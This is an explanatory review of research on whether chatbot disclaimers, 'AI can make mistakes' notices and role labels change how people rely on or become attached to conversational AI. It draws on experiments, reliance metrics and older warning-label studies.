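# Do disclaimers and role labels change how people rely on conversational AI?

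## Stated limits, role labels and how reliance is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to compose replies. People turn to chatbots for facts, homework, medical questions, relationship advice and company. Because the replies can be wrong, and some users come to treat the program as an expert or a friend, developers add short texts to the conversation about what the program is and what it cannot do. Findings on whether these texts change what people believe, check, follow and confide depend a good deal on what researchers choose to measure.

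In an invented but ordinary case, a student signs up for a study app, and the first screen explains that they will be talking to an AI, not a person. The chat window is headed "Maya, your statistics tutor", and small print beneath the typing box reads "AI can make mistakes". After an hour of practice problems, the student mentions lying awake worrying about the exam, and Maya's reply includes "This is not therapy".

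An accuracy notice is a general statement that the AI may be wrong, such as the one that begins "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) counts such general warnings among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy. A scope disclaimer states that the service is not a certain kind of help, as in "This is not therapy". A non-human notice tells the user, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to an AI. The term "stated limit" covers all three.

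The heading "your statistics tutor" is a role label, a name or description of what the chatbot is or what it is for. Other common role labels are "assistant", "companion" and "therapist". A role label can conflict with a stated limit on the same screen, since "tutor" suggests competence in statistics while the small print suggests caution.

A disclaimer's position matters because it determines when and how often users see it. A line at the foot of the page is there with every message, so users may habituate to it, responding less as they see it repeatedly. A sign-up screen appears once, perhaps weeks before the conversation where it would be useful. A sentence inside the reply appears next to the advice it qualifies. Timed reminders interrupt a long session after a fixed interval, whatever the user is discussing.

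These words also come from different sources. Product teams usually write the footers and sign-up screens. Legislators can require them to do so. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. The model writes many of the sentences inside replies, guided by its training and by a system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer supplies before the conversation starts. Some developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and use it in training or evaluation. The categories can overlap. For an experiment on disclaimers in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked a model to describe its own limitations, then attached the text unchanged to every answer. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt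 it to your specific problem".

Stated limits and role labels compete for influence with the rest of the conversation, including three features that recur in the research: tone, memory and persona. Tone is the manner of the replies, such as warm, formal, confident or hesitant. Memory is the chatbot's retention and use of what a user said in earlier conversations, as when Maya asks how last week's mock exam went. Persona is the stable character that a chatbot displays through its name, personality, self-description and claimed feelings. These features are hard to vary one at a time. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the system prompt to give ChatGPT a professional spoken manner for some users and a more emotionally expressive one for others. The content of the replies changed along with the voice, so a difference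 between the two groups could not be attributed to tone alone.

### What a notice could change

Reliance means acting on a chatbot's output. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that being without it causes distress, or that it displaces other support. The student might check every formula against a textbook and still feel unable to sleep without talking to Maya, or might copy every formula and feel nothing for Maya. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, between overreliance on tasks and emotional overdependence, in which users form attachments that may displace human contact. The distinction matters for stated limits because different notices address different problems. Even an accuracy notice that made the student check every formula would give little reason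 to expect a weaker attachment, while a notice that Maya is not human could in principle weaken the attachment without changing how the student uses the formulas.

Trust is a separate concept, an attitude that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

People can follow advice from a system they distrust because a deadline is close or checking is tedious, or ignore advice from a system they admire. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendation (r = .425), accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Evidence that a notice lowers trust ratings is therefore not enough to show that it changes what people do.

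Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two steps between the attitude and the act, scepticism and verification. Scepticism means recognising that a reply may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. The last step is reliance, which is whether the reply affects the decision. Suppose that Maya gives a wrong formula. The student may doubt it and use it anyway, may look it up on a page that repeats the mistake, or may reject it on a hunch without checking. An accuracy notice acts most directly on scepticism, and its effect can stop there if checking is slow. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured scepticism itself, so researchers often infer the earlier steps from the final answer.

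The goal is appropriate reliance, not simply less reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own answer, and not otherwise. Overreliance means following it when its advice is wrong or no better than one's own answer. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note that deferring to a system that is almost always right is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it errs. In most experiments, researchers nevertheless grade people by outcome, because that is what they can score.

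### The two-stage test

Experiments usually use the judge-advisor framework, a design from research on advice between people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers know which advice is good, and they show the disclaimer or role label to a random subset of participants. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a similar sequence of answer, advice and second answer.

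Participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice so that researchers can separate influence from coincidence. Someone who had already chosen option B, and still chooses B after the AI recommends it, may have ignored the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports both an agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the AI, and a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. If a participant's first answers match the AI on 70 of 100 questions, and the participant keeps those answers and switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the other 30, the agreement fraction is 0.80 and the switch fraction is 10 out of 30, or 0.33.

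For numerical questions, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates 600, receives advice of 400 and gives a final answer of 450, the weight is (450 − 600) / (400 − 600) = 0.75, meaning they moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Negative values mean movement away from the advice, and values above 1 mean overshooting it. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the divisor is small. Bo and colleagues had one participant who went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, a weight of −69.3, and they excluded such extremes. They also had to decide how much movement counts as reliance, and the share of trials in which people relied on the advice fell from 79.7% with a threshold of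 0.01 to 32.7% with a threshold of 0.99.

Weight of advice does not measure whether people were wise to move toward the advice. To assess this, researchers take the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice and sort them by whether following the advice would have improved the answer. Below, "good advice" means advice that would have improved it, and "bad advice" means the rest.

relative AI reliance = cases of following good advice / all cases of good advice

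relative self-reliance = cases of rejecting bad advice / all cases of bad advice

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance / (1 − relative self-reliance)

The divisor in the last formula is the rate at which people follow bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that they follow good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means that they follow good advice more often. The ratio comes from an experiment on disclaimers by Bo and colleagues, who call the first quantity "relative LLM reliance". Definitions also vary between papers. Passi and colleagues' version of correct AI reliance includes people whose first answer was already right, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

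The rates at which people follow good and bad advice need to be reported together, as an invented example shows. One hundred people initially disagree with the AI; 50 then receive good advice and 50 bad. Without a notice, 40 follow the good advice and 30 follow the bad. The second column of figures gives results for a notice that makes people follow less advice of both kinds, and the third for a notice that makes them more selective.

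| | No notice | Less following overall | Better discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow good advice (of 50) | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Follow bad advice (of 50) | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| Right decisions about the advice (of 100) | 60 | 58 | 72 |

In the middle case, overreliance drops from 30 people to 24, but eight people also give up advice that would have helped them. The ratio of how often people follow correct advice to how often they follow incorrect advice is 1.33 both before the notice (0.80/0.60) and after it (0.64/0.48), so people rely on the advice less but are no better at telling good advice from bad. Reporting only the drop in overreliance would make the notice look like a success.

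Such a notice does more harm when the chatbot is more accurate. Experiments often give equal amounts of good and bad advice, but real products may not. If 900 of 1,000 people received good advice, the same following rates would give 760 right decisions without the notice and 628 with it. The ratio of good to bad advice followed can also be high when very few people follow any advice. If 10 of 50 people followed good advice and 5 of 50 followed bad advice, the ratio would be 2.0, but only 55 of the 100 decisions would be right.

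An increase in appropriate reliance can also be misread. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell them apart. When advice is right more often than wrong, people can raise their overall score just by following both correct and incorrect advice more often.

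The two-stage test also differs from ordinary use. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first prompts people to think, a step many users at home will skip, and their participants could not ask the chatbot follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues add that influence in a real conversation builds up over many turns, and that a reply may be partly right. Reliance on personal advice is even harder to measure. If the student asks Maya whether to drop the course, there is no answer key for sorting good reliance from bad.

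### Questionnaires on emotional dependence

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence by asking people to rate statements about themselves. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* used four statements, about relying on AI to calm down, feeling uneasy when the usual application is unavailable, struggling to manage emotions without it, and finding it hard to stop using it. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their score was the average of the four ratings, with no cut-off for a diagnosis.

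Fang and colleagues adapted part of an existing scale about dependence on other people to ask about a chatbot instead. It measures distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it, again from 1 to 5. Their participants averaged 1.45 after the first week. A notice could lower an average so near the minimum only slightly, so a null result in such a sample would be weak evidence of how notices affect heavily attached users.

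Other scales try to measure practical and emotional need separately. The LLM-D12 measures instrumental dependency with statements such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", and relationship dependency with statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, 2026). *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) makes clear that the scale does not diagnose addiction.

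In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and sorted them into work on compulsive use, cognitive overreliance and emotional dependence. They found that questionnaires often mixed the three. One counted "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" towards the same score, so a change in that score could reflect a change in habit, attachment or both.

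People's own sense of being dependent may not match the scales either. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent, but as a group their scores on existing measures did not indicate dependence. Participants described using chatbots constantly, being drawn to their efficiency and handing tasks over to them. A student who feels no distress when a chatbot is offline, but no longer starts a problem without it, could score low on a scale that measures craving and still have good reason to worry.

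## What research on warning labels outside AI found

Researchers have studied warnings on cigarettes, machinery, medicines and investments for decades. Much of their work uses the communication–human information processing model, a stage model that the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed with colleagues. In Wogalter and colleagues' (2002) account, a source such as a manufacturer sends a warning through a channel such as a printed label. The recipient then has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and find it worth acting on before their behaviour changes.

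Conzola and Wogalter (2001), who used the model to organise research on workplace warnings, split noticing into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there while taking in the information. A warning can fail at any stage, and the losses multiply. If 80% of people got through each of the four stages from noticing to motivation, only about 41% would act (0.8⁴). In practice the stages affect one another, since someone who has used a product safely for years may never look for a warning. The model is still useful for working out why a warning fails. Larger type may help if people have not seen the text, but it will do little if they have read it and disagree.

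### Noticing and habituation

Web browsers offer unusually good evidence on whether people notice warnings, because browser developers can record what people do when a warning appears on their own computers. Early browsers relied on passive indicators, such as a padlock near the web address, that didn't interrupt the user. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people looked at these indicators while browsing normally. It also describes a test in which 60 people who thought they were in a shopping study received emails linking to phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The sites fooled people 90% of the time when Internet Explorer showed a passive warning, 45% of the time when it showed one that interrupted them, and never when Firefox showed an interrupting warning.

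By 2013, Firefox and Google Chrome both showed full-page warnings that users had to click through to continue. Akhawe and Felt studied how users responded to 25.4 million of these warnings, using data from people who had agreed to share it. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site, so a lower figure means more people heeded the warning. A certificate warning appears when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity.

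| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most of the people who saw them, although many security experts believed that users ignored such messages. In earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning. In one of those studies, 46% of participants explained that they had felt safe in the laboratory or had wanted to finish the task. Laboratory experiments can therefore make a warning seem less effective than it is.

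Besides interrupting people, the phishing and malware warnings had the advantage of being about the specific site a person was about to open, and they were almost never wrong. But certificate warnings often resulted from harmless errors by the site's owner, so a user who clicked through without harm had some reason to ignore the next one.

Akhawe and Felt found a pattern in Chrome's certificate warnings that fits habituation. The most common error made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. A rarer error made up 17.6% and had a click-through rate of 57.4%. People also decided faster when the error was common, with about half of those warnings ending in a click within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer error. The data do not track individuals over time, so they cannot show habituation directly. People may instead have clicked through the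 common error more often because it occurred on sites where ignoring it was safe. Akhawe and Felt doubt this explanation because Firefox users, who did not see the type of error in the main warning, went on to confirm their choice at similar rates for every type.

Some of the gap between the two browsers may also come from how often they repeated warnings. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Seeing more warnings could also have made Chrome users less attentive to them.

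Extra clicks did not seem to deter people from continuing past browser warnings. Chrome required two clicks to get past its phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. People also rarely looked for an explanation. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody opened the technical details in Firefox, so developers have to put information that matters to the decision in the warning itself.

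### Understanding and believing

Sellers of dietary supplements in the United States must state that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated their claims, and that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". This statement is similar in form to a chatbot's scope disclaimer. *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, in the Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter, summarises a review of the research, which found that consumers either did not notice the statement or reported that it did not change their view of the product. In randomised tests, people who saw the disclaimer viewed the product much as people who did not see it. Many who read the disclaimer still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product.

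A disclaimer can also raise confidence. The FDA's *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* tested statements about the strength of the evidence behind health claims for supplements. The statements were meant to lower people's ratings of the scientific evidence, but under one of the labelling schemes, the statements on better-supported claims raised those ratings. Participants may have taken the qualification as a sign that someone had checked the claim.

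The most detailed evidence on wording comes from studies of mutual fund advertisements. Funds advertise high past returns, which do little to predict future returns. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires a warning that "past performance does not guarantee future results". Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people versions of an advertisement for an invented fund that had outperformed its competitors. The required warning changed neither what people expected the fund to earn nor their willingness to invest. They also tested a stronger warning, which told readers not to expect the performance to continue because successful funds generally do not stay ahead and past success is often due to chance. According to *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015), the stronger warning reduced expectations and willingness to invest by 12% to 23%, depending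 on the measure.

In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) asked 167 people to choose between a fund with steadily rising returns and another with the same average return but no pattern. The longer the run of rising returns, the more strongly people preferred that fund, whether or not they saw the SEC's standard warning. Most people shown the warning noticed it. When later given a list of statements, 81.4% of them recognised it, compared with 7.3% of those who had not seen it.

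Participants mostly took the warning to mean that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator". They gave that reading an average of 7.02 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.29 for the reading that past performance is irrelevant. They also agreed strongly that past performance guarantees nothing, whether or not they had seen the warning. The warning therefore repeated something they already accepted, and it was compatible with the belief it was supposed to correct, that past performance is a helpful indicator.

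In a second experiment, with 120 people, Johnson and colleagues tested a stronger warning that research had shown funds do no better than luck, so past performance was irrelevant. Average willingness to buy was 5.68 with this warning and 6.59 with the standard one. Moving the warnings from the bottom of the advertisement to the top had no measurable effect on willingness to buy. In a third experiment, the stronger warning removed people's stated preference for the fund with the longer record. But when the same participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between the two funds, they put $541 into that fund after the stronger warning and $604 after the standard one, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance.

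Experience does not reliably make up for a weakly worded disclaimer. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton ran three experiments with 1,600 people, who made sixty investment choices and saw the result after each. Participants kept choosing funds based on past performance, even though they could have learned from the results that this did not work. The standard disclaimer did not help most of them.

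Specific information can correct expectations better than a general caution. Taha describes studies of testimonials done for the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. When advertisements carried warnings such as "results not typical", 22.6% to 50.8% of participants still expected at least half of new customers to do about as well as the people in the advertisement. Another study used an advertisement that quoted people who had lost 48 to 72 pounds, and 39% of readers thought that new users would lose at least 40 pounds on average. That figure fell to 10% when the advertisement added that the average user lost about 10 pounds, although 42% of these readers still expected new users to lose at least 20 pounds.

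A timely reminder of something people already know can also help. In an experiment that Taha recounts, people rated a fund company much less favourably after an advertisement included the fact that its two successful funds were among 30. Participants who did not see the reminder also assumed that the company ran many funds, but they did not think about the others unprompted. The reminder made no significant difference to participants with weaker statistical reasoning.

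Part of the difficulty is that readers infer more from an advertisement than it states. Taha (2019), in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs*, explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which listeners assume that whatever a speaker says is relevant. If a shopkeeper tells a hungry customer about a nearby restaurant, the customer infers that it is open. Similarly, a reader who sees past returns in large type infers that they are a reason to invest, since the company would have no other reason to print them. Cigarette makers advertised additive-free tobacco with a disclaimer that it was no safer, but many smokers still believed it was.

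### From belief to behaviour

People may believe a warning without knowing how to act on it. The magazine CFO reported an experiment in which investors without professional training read a company's press release, with or without a cautionary disclaimer. Those who saw the disclaimer rated the information less reliable, at 4.86 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 for those who didn't. Both groups then lowered their valuations of the company by about the same amount. In the previous section's terms, the disclaimer increased scepticism without changing reliance.

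Reviews of product warnings show a similar gap. In their 2004 meta-analyses, Argo and Main treated attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance as separate outcomes, because a warning that succeeds on one may not succeed on the next. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) pooled 243 effect sizes from 66 articles and notes that many questions remained open after several earlier meta-analyses.

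In *Warnings on alcohol containers and advertisements*, Wilkinson and Room found that American alcohol labels had made more people aware of the message, with little evidence of an effect on drinking. They found that tobacco warnings had clear effects on behaviour, but these warnings came alongside taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws, so the labels don't explain all of the difference. Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015) pooled 37 experimental studies in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* and found that warnings with pictures held attention better than text alone, provoked stronger reactions and did more to increase people's intentions to quit.

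Labels can change simple choices. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food*, pooled randomised trials and found that people were 26% less likely to choose a product that carried a health warning. Some of these choices were hypothetical, though, and picking a different drink on a screen takes very little effort.

*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experiments and found that the required messages increased confusion in all of them. In the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the messages were ineffective or harmful. In the paper's own experiment, 317 people saw advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who read a government-mandated disclaimer were more likely to recommend the dentist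 without the credentials. This is strong evidence against legal qualifications at the edge of an advertisement. It does not conflict with the browser results, where the warning was the main thing on the screen and recommended an easy action.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A stated limit may also affect the person who gives the advice. Most research on this concerns conflicts of interest, as when a financial adviser earns commission on the product they recommend. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on such conflicts rely on disclosure.

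In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by having participants estimate the value of a jar of coins after a brief look, with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more when the guess was high. Disclosing this incentive led advisers to exaggerate more. Some did so to counter the discounting they expected from estimators, and some felt that the warning made exaggeration more acceptable. Estimators did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the extra bias.

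*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, re-examined these mechanisms and found that disclosure backfired when recipients discounted the advice too little. Seeing biased advice beside unbiased advice helped people correct for the bias. Experiments by Sunita Sah and colleagues found that disclosure can lower trust in an adviser while increasing the pressure people feel to comply, for instance because refusing would look like an accusation. In these experiments, trust and reliance moved in opposite directions.

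Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure looks most effective in experiments where the adviser's deliberate lying is unrealistically obvious. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Because recipients might also take disclosure as proof of honesty, Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, tested notices that said they were required by law.

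### Labels on AI-made messages and videos

Labels that identify content as AI-generated are the closest parallel to notices that a chatbot is not human. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

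In terms of the stage model, readers noticed, understood and believed the label, but it had no effect. They did not necessarily reason badly, since a good argument for paying athletes is no worse because a program wrote it. The word "expert" may also have reassured them. The experiment shows that people do not automatically discount AI-written arguments. It provides less evidence about cases where the source should matter, such as claims that readers cannot check for themselves.

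Deepfakes, AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, provide a harder test because a viewer who knows that a video is fake has good reason to disregard it. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*. The first two used a one-minute video in which an invented local politician appears to confess to wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Most people still relied on the video when they judged whether the man was guilty, including many who believed the warning. The task may have encouraged this, since participants knew little else about the man and were asked about his guilt.

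Feelings may respond to corrections more slowly than beliefs do. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made people less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. General advice on media literacy had almost no measurable effect. Most of the ill feeling toward the politicians had faded by the end of the week, with or without a correction.

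A general caution also does little to help people tell real from fake. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, about what one would expect from guessing. Labels can even mislead people. In a study covered by the news site The Debrief, disclosing that AI was involved made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. The average change in credibility alone would have hidden these opposite effects.

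### What to expect from notices in chatbots

These findings give little reason to expect much from a permanent disclaimer below the typing box. It is more like the browser's padlock icon than a full-page warning, and it appears whether or not the reply contains an error. If a chatbot were right in 95 of every 100 replies, the disclaimer would appear with all 100 and wouldn't help the user find the five wrong ones. A user who stopped reading it would be reacting much as Chrome users did to their most common certificate warning. Timed reminders do interrupt the user, but they are no more likely to appear at a moment of risk.

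A notice that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness as the SEC's wording. A user can agree with it and still take this particular answer to be correct, just as investors agreed that past returns guarantee nothing. Stronger wording worked for mutual funds partly because the advice to ignore past performance was simple and nearly always right. Advising people to ignore a chatbot's answers would be wrong, since many of them are good. The statement of typical results and the warning about one particular site are more promising models, because they show people how much to doubt or when. For chatbots, this would mean stating which kinds of question go wrong, how often, or which sentence in a reply needs checking.

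The effect of a notice should also depend on how easy it is to follow. Leaving a suspicious website takes a second, but checking a drug dose takes longer, and finding someone else to talk to at three in the morning may be impossible. The older research contains almost nothing about emotional dependence, because researchers were studying purchases, beliefs and safety precautions. The deepfake experiments are the closest evidence, and they give reason to doubt that knowing what something is will change how a person feels about it.

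A chatbot also differs from a cigarette packet in ways that could make its warnings more or less effective. It answers each person separately, so it could attach a caution to a reply about mixing medicines and leave it off a poem. That would avoid many of the false alarms that wear people out. But the chatbot would have to detect when it is likely to be wrong, whereas browsers check sites against an outside list. A user can also ask what the caution means, and a good reply might correct the kind of misreading that Johnson and colleagues found among investors.

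With a chatbot, the warning and the advice often come from the same source, as they did in the coin-jar experiments. A chatbot earns no commission, and those experiments don't show that a program exaggerates after disclosing a limit. But the company behind it has commercial interests, and could treat a notice as permission to make everything else on the screen more persuasive. Users might also think a chatbot is candid if it often admits it can be wrong, and trust the rest of its reply more.

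Unlike a printed label, a chatbot can also contradict its own warning a minute after the user reads it. Grice's account of conversation suggests that the later message will count for more. If the student asks Maya whether a formula is right and Maya answers "Yes, definitely", that answer is newer than the small print, addresses the student's own question and appears to settle it.

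## Experiments on the notice that AI can make mistakes

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the exact wording of ChatGPT's own accuracy notice with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short patient cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. Feedback labelled as ChatGPT's then explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and the student could keep or change the answer. A randomly chosen group saw a prominent notice with the feedback: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

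The rate of changed diagnoses was 15.3% without the notice and 15.9% with it. The researchers' statistical model gave an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 means equal odds in both groups. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, those limits correspond to rates of about 8% and 32%. The trial found no evidence that the notice works, but its results are also compatible with the notice halving or doubling the rate at which students change their diagnoses.

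Few students followed the feedback in either group, which left less room for a notice to reduce reliance. The average weight of advice was 0.15, which Kıyak and colleagues contrast with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. They suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that another caution made no difference. The comparison with 0.30 is rough, though, because a student with two diagnoses can only stay or switch, so 0.15 is in effect the share of diagnoses that students changed. Some students may also have kept their first choice because they had just committed to it, regardless of what they thought of ChatGPT.

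The trial also cannot show whether the students were right to resist. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to include signs of both diagnoses, which kept the opposing feedback plausible whichever diagnosis a student had chosen. But this also meant that no answer was wrong, so the trial could not measure overreliance.

One result weakly suggests that the notice affected how students thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice tended to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it (p = .059). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the notice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05, so this one falls just short. If the difference is real, the notice made students more willing to argue with the advice but did not change how often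 they took it.

Medical training does not always produce this much resistance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not test the effect of a notice, but these physicians had presumably learned more about AI's faults than they could from a one-line notice, and the errors still lowered their scores.

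### Telling good advice from bad

In the experiment that supplied the appropriate reliance ratio, Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each of two photographed jars. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, had written the advice in advance, and participants were as likely to get good advice as bad. One hundred participants saw an accuracy notice at the end of every piece of advice, and 99 saw the advice alone. The researchers tested different measures on the other two groups.

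The table covers only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, "followed" means the participant moved their estimate more than halfway to the advised number.

| | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed good advice | 66% | 71% |
| Logic: followed bad advice | 56% | 44% |
| Logic: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 |
| Jars: followed good advice | 80% | 74% |
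| Jars: followed bad advice | 61% | 53% |
| Jars: appropriate reliance ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the notice followed bad advice less often than people who didn't (0.44 versus 0.56), and followed good advice no less often (0.71 versus 0.66). Dividing the rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice gives 1.61 with the notice and 1.18 without it, which matches the published ratios apart from rounding. The increase was statistically significant (p = .04). Bo and colleagues also tested other measures, including highlighting the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest, but none raised the ratio significantly.

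Bo and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the notice reduced both overreliance and underreliance on the logic questions. The rise in following good advice could easily have been chance (p = .2), and the fall in following bad advice, from 56% to 44%, was of borderline significance (p = .05). Each group also gave only about 200 answers to the logic questions, and about 87% of first answers differed from the advice. If half of those cases involved bad advice, the fall amounts to about ten decisions.

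Bo and colleagues also ran many tests, including twelve published comparisons for the notice alone. These covered three measures on the logic questions and the same three on the jars under each of three definitions of reliance. If the notice had no effect, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²). These tests overlap, so the true figure is lower. Still, a common correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about .004, and no result for the notice is close to that.

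The p-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. In one comparison where two groups had the same published rate, the p-value is .5, while a two-sided test would give a value near 1. On a two-sided test, the .04 would be roughly .08. In the result's favour, Bo and colleagues registered their design and analysis in advance, and the ratio rose in all four of their comparisons. People who saw the notice also gained less confidence after following bad advice on the logic questions than after following good advice (p = .04). No other group showed this difference.

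Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ measurably between people who saw the notice and people who did not. Across all the groups, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. Part of the reason is that the ratio counts rejecting bad advice as a success even if the person's own answer is also wrong, as most first answers were. Suppose the notice led people to reject 12 more pieces of bad advice out of every 100. If their first answers were right in 36% of those cases, the notice would save only about four correct answers.

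The jar results look more like a general drop in reliance. People who saw the notice moved less toward the advice overall (p = .03). They also followed both good and bad advice less often, although the jar differences in the table are not individually significant. If those rates are accurate, the notice raises right decisions about the advice from 59.5 to 60.5 per 100 when half the advice is good, but lowers them from about 76 to 71 when 90% is good.

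The same trade-off appears in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), where people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A notice that only lowers trust would therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

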